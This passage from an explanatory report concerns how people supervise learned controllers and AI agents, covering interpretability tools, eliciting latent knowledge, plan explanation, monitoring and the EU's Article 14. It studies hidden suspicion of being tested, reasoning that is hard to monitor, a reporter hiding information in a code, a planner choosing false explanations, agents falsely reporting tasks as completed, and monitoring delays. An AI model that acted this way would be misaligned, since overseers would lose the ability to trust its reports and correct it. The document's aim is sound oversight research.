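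They then asked another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to read each exchange and predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Giving it activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions for either of the two models they studied. Two other companies' models did no better with the tools, and an automated overnight search for better ways to use them did not improve the predictions either.

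The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but rarely how they were connected. Among the claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's text stated the causal link for only 0.6%. For the tank, this would be like reading that the controller represents both "morning demand" and "stop the pump" without learning whether one causes the other.

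The null result is for everyday behaviour in ordinary models, while most of the successes come from models that researchers had deliberately altered in one narrow way, which may leave an unusually clear trace. The test also excluded direct experiments on the model, because they would have revealed the answer. Engineers with a good simulator of the tank can experiment. If they suspect the controller stopped the pump because of the morning demand, they can change the demand in the simulator and see whether the controller still stops the pump.

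These tools all require the studied system to be a language model, because the verbaliser and the oracle are modified copies of it. A network trained only to set a pump's speed does not process language, so engineers would have to connect its activity to a separate language model. These experiments do not show how well that would work.

### Written reasoning and self-reports

A controller built on a language model can write out its reasoning before it acts, or answer questions about it afterwards. This needs no extra tool, and the output is in terms the supervisor understands. Researchers check such explanations by changing the input. If the controller writes that it stopped the pump because the factory closes at three, engineers can remove the closing time from its input and run it again. If the controller still stops the pump, the closing time was not necessary for the decision.

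Many experiments use a planted hint, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. If the model's answer changes when researchers remove the hint, the hint influenced the answer, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete. Karvonen, Ong and their co-workers also found unfaithful reasoning in models' responses to ordinary prompts, without planted hints. They found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even with access to the model's written reasoning.

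Models may also leave out what they have concluded about their situation. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the model's internal activity showed signs 16% of the time that it suspected a test, although it never said so. On a standard set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. These figures come from natural language autoencoders, which can be wrong, and nobody can observe the suspicion directly. But the same tool found such signs in less than 1% of real conversations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer of them after making the tests more realistic. The tool therefore seems to measure something that the written reasoning omits.

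Other information goes unreported because the model cannot put it into an answer. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small language model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model did better when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of the model's own activity than when it read the text, so its activity held information that direct questions did not bring out. Self-reports can also depend on the wording. The models that had learned facts about invented people answered open questions about them with over 80% accuracy, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

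*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, provides some evidence that models can report on their internal states. When researchers insert a concept into a model's activity, the model can sometimes identify it. A supervisor who relies on self-reports needs them to be more reliable than this, and also needs to know which ones to trust.

Training can improve self-reports. Karvonen, Ong and their co-workers trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially on new cases, including prompts from a different source and planted hints that the training had not included. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words produced weaker and mixed results. Good results with planted hints may also be weak evidence about other situations. The paper cites an earlier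 method that gained 35 percentage points in hint experiments but only 2 on more general questions.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can work without writing down its steps may leave its supervisor little trace of why it acted.

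### Eliciting latent knowledge

Suppose engineers train a controller to answer questions about its process model by rewarding answers that people judge correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this could fail even if the controller's model is accurate and every judgment is right.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery using plans too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the machinery carries out a given plan. Another part searches for plans whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the forecast video would still show a diamond. To produce that forecast, the predictor may well have to represent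 the theft and the picture, in which case it contains the information people need.

The natural remedy is to attach a "reporter", an extra network that takes in the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train it on cases where they know the answer. At least two different kinds of reporter would do well in training: a direct translator, which reports the predictor's own representation of the diamond, and a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe.

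| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond is there | Diamond is there | Diamond is there |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
| A thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture | Diamond is gone | Diamond is there | Diamond is there |

If the training contains only cases like the first two, both reporters get a perfect score. If some cases of the third kind are included, training favours the wrong reporter, the human simulator. With 20 such cases among 1,000 examples, it matches every label, while the direct translator matches 98%. The probe that picked up the gauge's reading instead of the water level had the same fault on a small scale.

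Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it would produce a human simulator anyway. The main proposals and counterexamples are:

- **Better labels.** People could use more sensors, more time and help from other AI systems, so that fewer tricks fool them. The reporter could then simulate these better-informed people, and it would fail wherever a trick fools them too.
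- **A penalty for complexity.** Simulating a person sounds harder than reading off a fact. But if the predictor describes the world in very unfamiliar terms, translating them could take a more complicated network than simulating a person does.
- **A penalty for computing time.** This should also count against simulating a person's reasoning. Again, the translation could be slower, for instance if the reporter had to work out which of a huge number of tiny details make up the diamond.
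- **A penalty for using the forecast video.** A human simulator has to know what people will see, so training could discourage the reporter from using anything that depends on the video. The simulator could get around this by working out what the video will show from its causes.
- **A requirement to be useful to another AI.** Answers about what really happened should help a second system make predictions. A reporter could meet this requirement with answers that match human beliefs but carry the extra information in a hidden code, such as the choice of words.

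Several of these counterexamples depend on the predictor using concepts that don't match people's. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the problem of finding human concepts in such a model. Even a reporter with no tendency to simulate people would have difficulty if nothing inside the predictor corresponded neatly to "the diamond".

The breaker only has to describe a possible situation, however unlikely, so the counterexamples show that none of these methods guarantees an honest reporter, but not that training usually produces a human simulator. In a talk also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argues that solving only the most straightforward cases would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely. One such case is a video model that predicts the next frame by inferring the positions and velocities of objects. There is little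 doubt about what that model represents or how to describe it to a person.

Some researchers look for the answer in the activity itself. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes the aim as finding patterns that point to the truth even where the system's output is false. The translation tools have the same aim, but the supervisor still cannot tell whether their translations are true. An activation oracle is trained on questions that people can already answer, and the supervisor wants to use it on ones they cannot. A natural language autoencoder does not need known answers in its main training, but its reconstruction score would also be high for the swapped code in the tank example. Researchers can test these tools on secret words and invented biographies because they planted that information themselves. They cannot check the tools this way when a controller has learned something no person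 knows.

### Use in development and in operation

Barrett and colleagues divide an AI system's life into development and operation. They expect monitoring during operation to cover the AI's behaviour and the system around it, and consider direct examination of the AI's internals "more appropriate for the development lifecycle phase".

The best examples so far come from development, when researchers have time to check a tool's output. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. Natural language autoencoders suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They could confirm the cause in the training data, so the autoencoders'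 explanation did not need to be right in every detail.

The computation required has also been an obstacle to using natural language autoencoders in operation. An autoencoder writes hundreds of words or pieces of words to describe each piece of activity, which Anthropic considered impractical for long transcripts and for large-scale monitoring during training. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activity over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging made it easier, up to a point, to detect when a model was inventing facts, because signs of this were present throughout the passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at one position and were diluted in the average.

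A year after Barrett and colleagues' study, in the December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to examine models' internals during operation to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in both training and deployment. Lindsey thinks the concern that written reasoning will reveal less makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly.

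Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose that one decision in 1,000 is unsound, and that a monitor flags 90% of the unsound decisions and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 decisions, it flags 90 of the 100 unsound ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 sound ones. Only about one flag in 57 is correct, and the monitor misses ten unsound decisions. It is still useful if people can check each flag in another way and a separate safeguard limits the damage from the unsound decisions that the monitor misses.

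## Explaining the difference between the two models to the human

A supervisor seldom needs the controller's whole model to judge one surprising decision. A delivery robot's model may contain thousands of facts about roads, but its choice of route on a given day may depend on one fact that the supervisor lacks. If a program can find and report that fact, the supervisor can understand the decision without reading the rest of the model.

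### The smallest set of corrections

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as a search problem. They start with the machine's model, the human's model, and a plan π that is the best one available in the machine's model. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns the human's model into a new model M. Every correction must agree with the machine's model, and the explanation is complete if

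C(π, M) = C*(M)

where C(π, M) is what the plan costs in the corrected model and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. Model reconciliation means finding such a set, ideally the smallest.

Suppose a supervisor expects the robot to cross a river by the bridge, which takes 5 minutes, but the robot takes the tunnel, which takes 8. In the supervisor's model, the robot has wasted 3 minutes. But the bridge is closed, and adding this one fact to the supervisor's model reconciles it with the robot's, because the tunnel is then the fastest route available.

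The supervisor can also check that fact. If the robot's map is out of date and the bridge is open, the supervisor can find out with a phone call. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the human either to accept the correction or to dispute it and correct the machine.

The smallest explanation can stop working when the supervisor learns something else. Suppose there is also a ferry. The supervisor thinks the crossing takes 10 minutes with no wait, but it actually takes 6 minutes after a 4-minute wait. Both add up to 10, so the smallest explanation leaves the ferry out. If the supervisor later learns only that the crossing takes 6 minutes, the ferry seems faster than the tunnel and the robot's choice is puzzling again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer type of explanation that stays complete however much more of the machine's model the human learns. In this example, it would include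 both the bridge closure and the 4-minute wait for the ferry.

Tests of the search used standard planning problems, with parts of the machine's model deleted to produce an imaginary human's model. In one set of problems the models differed in ten places, and the explanation needed only two or three corrections. In another they differed in five, and the explanation needed four or all five. The search slows down sharply as the number of differences grows. On one problem it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

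Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the human's model is available in the same formal language as the machine's, and that the human can work out the best plan as well as the machine can. But real supervisors' beliefs are not written down in this form. There may also be several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) lets the human start the exchange instead. When the supervisor asks "why not the bridge?", the planner adds the constraint that the route must use the bridge, searches for such a route, and finds none.

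A machine can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what people expect. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe planners that weigh the two options by minimising

α × cost of the plan + β × cost of explaining + γ × penalty for remaining surprise

Suppose the bridge is open but now takes 9 minutes because of roadworks, and the supervisor still thinks it takes 5. Suppose also that all three weights are 1, an explanation adds 2, and the penalty is the 3 minutes that the tunnel seems to waste. The total is 8 + 3 = 11 for the tunnel without an explanation, 8 + 2 = 10 for the tunnel with one, and 9 for the bridge. The robot takes the bridge because it has the lowest total, even though the tunnel is faster. The supervisor expects the bridge, so the robot explains nothing and the supervisor never learns about the roadworks.

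Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the same search can produce lies. If the corrections no longer have to agree with the machine's model, a planner can choose false ones that make its plan look best. A supervisor who cannot read the model can check whether a stated fact is true, but not whether the explanation comes from the model.

### When the human has no word for the reason

Model reconciliation requires two lists of facts in the same terms, and a learned controller has no such list. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) gets around part of this problem with a method that runs the machine's model like a simulator instead of reading it. The only other requirement is that the method can recognise a set of concepts the human has chosen.

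The human proposes an alternative plan, and the method looks for a missing condition that the plan needs. It lists the human's concepts that are absent at the point where the plan fails. Then it runs the model in similar situations and crosses off any listed concept that is absent when the same action succeeds.

Suppose the robot's model predicts that crossing the bridge tonight would fail, and the supervisor has named three conditions that might matter: a dry road, daylight and light traffic. Tonight the traffic is light but the road is wet and it is dark, so the crossing might need a dry road or daylight. The program then finds another wet night with light traffic on which the crossing succeeds, which rules out both explanations. The real reason might be that tonight's wind would make the bridge sway in time with the robot's load, which the supervisor has never thought of. The program can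 report that the list of concepts is incomplete, but it cannot supply the missing one.

This warning is useful because a program that always gave an answer would have given the rain as the cause. Sreedharan and colleagues note that explanations made from people's own concepts can easily reinforce their confirmation biases. Their program therefore estimates how likely each explanation is to be correct, and can withhold those below a threshold.

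In tests on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and on variants of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the method found the right reason every time. For instance, one explanation was that the character could not simply walk left because a skull was in the way. But the researchers had chosen cases in which the list of concepts contained the reason, and the programs that recognised the concepts were more than 99% accurate. These conditions would be harder to meet with a controller in a real plant.

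Sreedharan and colleagues also tested on students whether people liked the explanations and, separately, whether they learned from them. In 19 of 20 responses, students chose an explanation that named the missing condition as more useful than one that only said which action had failed. That preference alone doesn't show that they learned more from it. In the other test, 48 students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box, and saw an explanation whenever they broke this rule. Those who saw the missing condition in words finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen an AI agent would focus on.

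The students therefore learned something about the game. They did not have to predict what an AI player would do next or say how sure they were, so the test can't show whether explanations also make people overconfident. This is a concern because, in the used-car experiment described earlier, people who saw more of the AI's assessment followed more of its advice, including more of its wrong advice.

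### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

If the supervisor lacks the concept that explains a decision, one remedy is to teach the supervisor that concept. The best evidence that this is possible comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. The overlap with human concepts may be smaller in the parts of a network that matter most for choosing a move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper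 layers with only 50% to 65%.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people do not have. Nobody can label examples of these for a probe, so the researchers used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. For each concept, the researchers looked for a list of weights v, with as few weights in use as possible, such that

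v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻ its activity along a worse one. The weights then pick out something that the preferred continuation has more of.

Most of the concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, then checked whether it chose the full version's moves in new positions. This teachability test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for those concepts at least as well as AlphaZero's games.

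Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human experiment. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
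|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Because the results are so uneven, the usual calculation across 13 concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than it looks.

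It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the solutions may only have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, and that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty. When they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, they found that random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less than training on a concept. They made no such comparison with the grandmasters, and they call the human experiment a proof of concept.

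In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which later allows White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

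A supervisor could explain that single move in ordinary chess terms, but the concept that connects it with the other puzzles is harder to state. The method produces no written description, and Schut and colleagues say their own attempts to describe the concepts may not capture them fully. People may therefore learn to use a machine's concept that nobody can put into words. This could help an operator recognise that a surprising action is sound, but it would not give an engineer a rule to write into a safety filter.

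Chess is also unusually well suited to this kind of teaching. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and AlphaZero can supply as many examples as needed. Above all, its moves are reliably better than the student's, so a student who agrees with it more often has improved. A supervisor can't be sure that a learned tank controller's decisions are better than their own. If the controller wrongly treats a burst pipe as heavy demand, lessons drawn from its decisions would teach the supervisor the same mistake and raise the supervisor's score for agreeing with it.

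### Teams with a member who keeps changing

A supervisor and a controller work together for much longer than an experiment lasts, so they might come to understand each other through experience. Psychologists who study human teams call this a shared mental model, meaning that members understand the task and one another's roles similarly enough to anticipate what the others will do. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, favour the view that members' models need only be compatible, like those of the refinery manager and the chief executive.

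Even in a well-trained human team, people may not notice that their models differ. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from heart surgery. At the end of an operation, the anaesthetist gives protamine, a drug that restores normal clotting. The anaesthetist must give it over 5 to 10 minutes, because a full dose at once can cause a life-threatening reaction. A trainee may not know this, since the drug that protamine reverses is given all at once. The surgeon can't see the mistake because a sterile drape is in the way.

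Seo and colleagues wrote a program that infers each person's belief from their actions, such as how often the trainee speaks to the surgeon. They tested it on 300 simulated operations, and the trainee had the wrong idea in 155 of them. The program had identified 119 of those 155 by the time the surgeon asked for the drug, before any harm was done. Its overall accuracy of 66.3% implies that it also raised about 65 false alarms. Such a program could supply the estimate of the human's beliefs that model reconciliation assumes is available. But it chose between only two possible beliefs, and the researchers had specified how a person with each belief would behave. Nobody can yet write down a learned controller's possible "beliefs" in this way, so the method is better suited to finding out what the supervisor thinks than what the controller's model contains.

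*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a person's model and an AI agent's model converge with experience at all. In a human team, people compare what they expected with what happened and adjust, so their models gradually converge. An AI agent may revise its plans faster than a person can follow, and its developers may change its model, its instructions or its tools between one task and the next.

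Regular updates can keep a supervisor's model from ever matching the controller's. Suppose the two models differ in 8 places, and each month's experience removes half of the differences. The number falls to 4, then 2, then 1. If a monthly update also adds 3 new differences, the number instead falls from 8 to 7, then 6.5, and levels off at 6 however long they work together. The observer of the leaking tank likewise corrected half of its error at every step but never eliminated it.

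Lou and colleagues think the result could be worse than a standstill. When an agent adapts to a person's responses, its own earlier output has already influenced those responses, so the two may settle on the same mistake and take their agreement as a good sign. Their paper is a commentary without new data, and it does not show how often this happens. The concern applies much less to a controller that stays the same between updates, and a plant's owner can insist on such a controller.

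Updates can also turn a correct lesson into a misleading one, which Lou and colleagues call "corrective obsolescence". Suppose the supervisor has learned that the delivery robot takes an unexpected route only when the faster one is closed. An update then makes the robot give more weight to avoiding tunnels, and the next day it takes the 10-minute ferry. The supervisor wrongly assumes that the tunnel is closed and sends the other vehicles by ferry too. Model reconciliation could in principle prevent this, since its corrections can cover costs and goals as well as facts about the world. Developers who wrote down the robot's costs can state the correction in one line of the release notes, but if the new preference came from further training, they may not know about it themselves.

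## Setting limits and auditing results instead of following each decision

A supervisor can also stop trying to follow the controller's individual decisions. For the water tank, the supervisor might let the controller run the pump at any speed as long as the level stays between 40 and 60 centimetres, and set an alarm to call a person if it does not. If the controller stops the pump at 45 centimetres, the supervisor does not need to act or know why. At the end of the month, the supervisor checks whether people had enough water and changes the limits if they did not.

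### Supervising before and after the action

The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided supervising automation into five functions: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that monitoring becomes less practical as automation grows. People lose vigilance when they watch a system for a long time, and watching closely enough to catch every error removes the benefit of automation.

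One example is an AI agent that acts as secretary to the head of a research group and handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent would save little time if the researcher had to approve every reply, but if the researcher looked only for overall patterns, the harm might already have happened before one appeared.

Baum and colleagues therefore move much of the supervisor's work to before and after the action. Beforehand, the supervisor writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. The table gives examples for the secretary and the tank.

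| Content | Secretary agent | Tank controller |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine messages and schedule meetings | Keep the level near 50 centimetres |
| Permissions | May decline meetings, but may not share unpublished work | May set the pump's speed, but may not open the drain |
| Considerations for cases that the rules do not settle | Students need supervision, even at short notice | A reserve for firefighters matters more than saving electricity |
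| Conditions for calling a person | The agent is unsure how to reply | The level leaves the range of 40 to 60 centimetres |

Afterwards, the supervisor compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda where necessary. The comparison can reveal harms that can't be seen in any single decision. The secretary agent might have a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot that was already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the declined meetings could be with students. The researcher would object to that pattern, though not to any one decision, and might only then realise that the agenda should have mentioned students.

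Managers have long delegated work by setting goals and checking results, but Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can also check and correct an employee's understanding in conversation. An AI agent may give the right answer in such a conversation without any lasting change in its behaviour, and it has not learned an organisation's unwritten expectations from colleagues. The supervisor no longer has to share the agent's model of each situation, but has to state goals and values much more explicitly than a manager would.

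A network trained only to set a pump's speed cannot accept a concern about firefighters as input. Engineers would have to turn the concern into a number, such as a higher minimum water level, or retrain the network.

This arrangement can fail if the supervisor leaves something important out of the agenda, engineers cannot put the agenda into a form the agent can use, the agent does not follow it, or nobody reads the records properly. Written agendas and regular inspections can also become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed, so an auditor who trusted those reports would have found nothing wrong.

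The approach works only if people can express the agenda as reasons, compare the agent's record with it, and make revisions that take effect quickly and reliably. Baum and colleagues think that current agents do not meet these conditions in any demanding sense, and conclude that organisations should put off high-risk uses until agents do.

### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, though people often call both "human oversight". They use "control" to mean technical and operational measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and governance. It finds failures, repairs damage, or gives people a reason to prevent the next failure.

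For the tank, an automatic safety filter that limits the inflow is control, and a monthly review of the records is oversight. An alarm is also oversight, and it prevents an overflow only if it leads to control, such as a person shutting off the pump. Baum and colleagues combine the two. Their audit is oversight, and the limits the agent must obey are control in this sense, even though they call setting those limits "anticipatory oversight".

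An organisation can truthfully say that people oversee its AI even if they only review what has already happened. Manheim and Homewood therefore want organisations to document which risk each measure addresses, when it acts, what it depends on and how it could fail. They also object to treating a person's presence as evidence of control, because someone who approves decisions by a fixed procedure, with no real opportunity to judge them, is part of the automation.

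### What two designs need to know about the AI

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop in which people observe the AI, assess the risk, decide what to do, and act. They recommend at least three layers of oversight. In their example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans:

- **Real-time:** a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report.
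- **Systemic:** a safety officer or developer notices that accuracy is falling across many scans and has the tool adjusted or retrained.
- **Compliance:** a compliance officer makes sure that the hospital and the tool's maker meet their legal and contractual duties.

The overseers might use system logs, the tool's inputs and outputs, estimates of its confidence, explanations of its results, and automatic alerts. They can collect much of this without looking inside the AI. For instance, a safety officer can compare the tool's diagnoses with patients' later test results. Confidence estimates and explanations, however, come from the AI or from tools that analyse it. Gaube and colleagues warn that explanations do not guarantee that overseers understand the system or can intervene reliably.

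Gaube and colleagues turned the design into a planning template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that each of two official overseers might leave a problem to the other. The trials tested whether the template helps people plan, but not whether it reduces errors. They also accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made up of many AI agents.

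*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes collecting more information from inside the system. It is designed for companies that run many AI agents, and it covers individual agents, groups of interacting agents, teams of people and agents, and the whole fleet. The company must record every part of an agent's state where its behaviour could drift, including its plan, the text it is working from and the results its tools return. Software then measures how far the plan has moved from the assigned task. The supervisor sees the agent's intent, the limits on its behaviour and a deviation score instead of the raw record.

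Telukunta and colleagues use Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem to argue that supervisors need a model of their agents, but the theorem is too weak to show this. A simpler argument is that a deviation score is useful only to someone who knows how the agent normally behaves and which deviations matter.

The design also has a condition for whether supervisors can cope:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

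V_agents is the variety of behaviour the agents can produce, V_human is the variety people can handle unaided, and G is the factor by which tools extend people's capacity. If a team can respond properly to 30 kinds of situation and the agents can produce 3,000, G must be at least 100. The tools sort and summarise the situations so that each of the team's 30 responses covers 100 kinds on average.

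Such a grouping is safe only if all the situations in a group call for the same response. Degani and Heymann could check a pilot's simplified groupings because they had a formal model of the autopilot. A company has no such model of a learned agent, so it cannot rule out that a summary hides an important difference. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate in practice.

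They also warn that a company that makes agents too easy to launch can end up with more than its supervisors can oversee. Ten agents form 45 pairs whose members could affect each other, and 100 agents form 4,950.

To judge agents by their results, Telukunta and colleagues borrow the idea of an error budget from software operations:

B = (1 − SLO) × N

N is the number of decisions and SLO, the service-level objective, is the share of them that must be acceptable. With an objective of 99.5% and 10,000 decisions, the budget is 50 errors. As the agents use it up, the company gives them less freedom and sends more decisions to people. But only the errors that people find count against the budget. If they find half of all errors, the agents will have made 100 by the time the budget runs out.

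The design of Gaube and colleagues could work for the tank's controller with only a record of water levels and pump speeds. The CASE design fits less well, because a network that outputs pump speeds produces no written plan to compare with its task. An agent built on a language model writes plans, but a written plan can leave out what determined the action. The deviation score would then measure how well the stated plan matches the task.

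The evidence that CASE is needed is stronger than the evidence that it works. Telukunta and colleagues examined 62 publicly reported failures of AI agents and found that 51 involved more than one of the four levels. None of 35 publicly described company deployments showed evidence of managing the interactions between agents. But language models initially classified the failures, and companies may have controls they do not publish. Nobody compared companies that use the design with companies that do not.

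### Applying limits inside an AI developer

Somebody has to maintain the limits and be able to enforce them in time. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for weaknesses in how an AI developer might supervise coding agents that work on its own software. They pieced together a generic developer from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws, without access to a real company, and analysed it with three methods from safety engineering.

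Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks whether a description of a control structure is complete and consistent. It produced about 50 findings. For four control actions, the public documents did not name anyone to carry them out:

- maintaining the policies on what agents can access
- assessing catastrophic risks and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work
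- reporting incidents

Developers may have people who do these jobs without saying so publicly. The documents named someone who could expand the use of a model before an audit, but no one who could reduce it.

The researchers also used STPA to look for unsafe control actions. One was a shutdown command that arrives after the agent has already done damage. The command is correct, but it may be late because the warning waited in a queue or the company took too long to approve the shutdown. In the STECA analysis, they also asked whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

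With the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), they looked for ways in which ordinary variations in people's work could combine into a failure even if every control worked as designed. Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends, so a warning may come after the agent's code has become part of the company's software. The analysis also found four ways in which controls could weaken:

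- Staff grant more exceptions and remove alarms that have never caught anything, which weakens several controls at once.
- The company switches to a new model while its monitors are still tuned to the old one.
- The agent's own code and tests become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

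Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of this happens. FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, but the researchers could not do that, and different analysts might have found different problems. The method also assumes that nobody deliberately works around the controls, so it does not cover an agent that tries to evade its monitors.

They recommend that developers regularly report figures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, the number and age of exceptions, and the amount of agent-written code relative to the number of reviewers. Developers would give the full data to an auditor and publish a summary. A company could use these figures to tell whether the limits still work, which it cannot learn from a lack of accidents alone.

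### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* sets out the human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected performance
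- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The article does not require overseers to know the system's process model or the reasons for every decision. An overseer of the tank might meet the first requirement with a good user model, which could include knowing that the controller handles ordinary demand well, that engineers have never tested it on a burst pipe, and that a stuck gauge can give it a wrong reading. Correct interpretation is harder with an opaque controller. Stopping in a safe state may also require more than an off switch. If people need water, turning off the controller is safe only if something else can run the pump.

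Baum and colleagues argue that setting limits and auditing results is compatible with Article 14, whose requirements vary with a system's risks, autonomy and context. They leave open whether an agent that fails their own conditions would break the law, because that depends on the case.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 14 is in Section 2. Telukunta and colleagues, writing in August 2026, give that month as the start of enforcement for high-risk systems, which was already out of date.

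For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education and critical infrastructure among these systems. For AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

Regulators will then have to decide how to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to this, because effective oversight depends partly on what the overseers understand. For example, an inspector can easily check that a stop button works but cannot easily check whether the operator will know when to press it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the duty to make overseers aware of over-reliance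 falls on the system's provider and is hard to enforce.

### When limits and audits are enough

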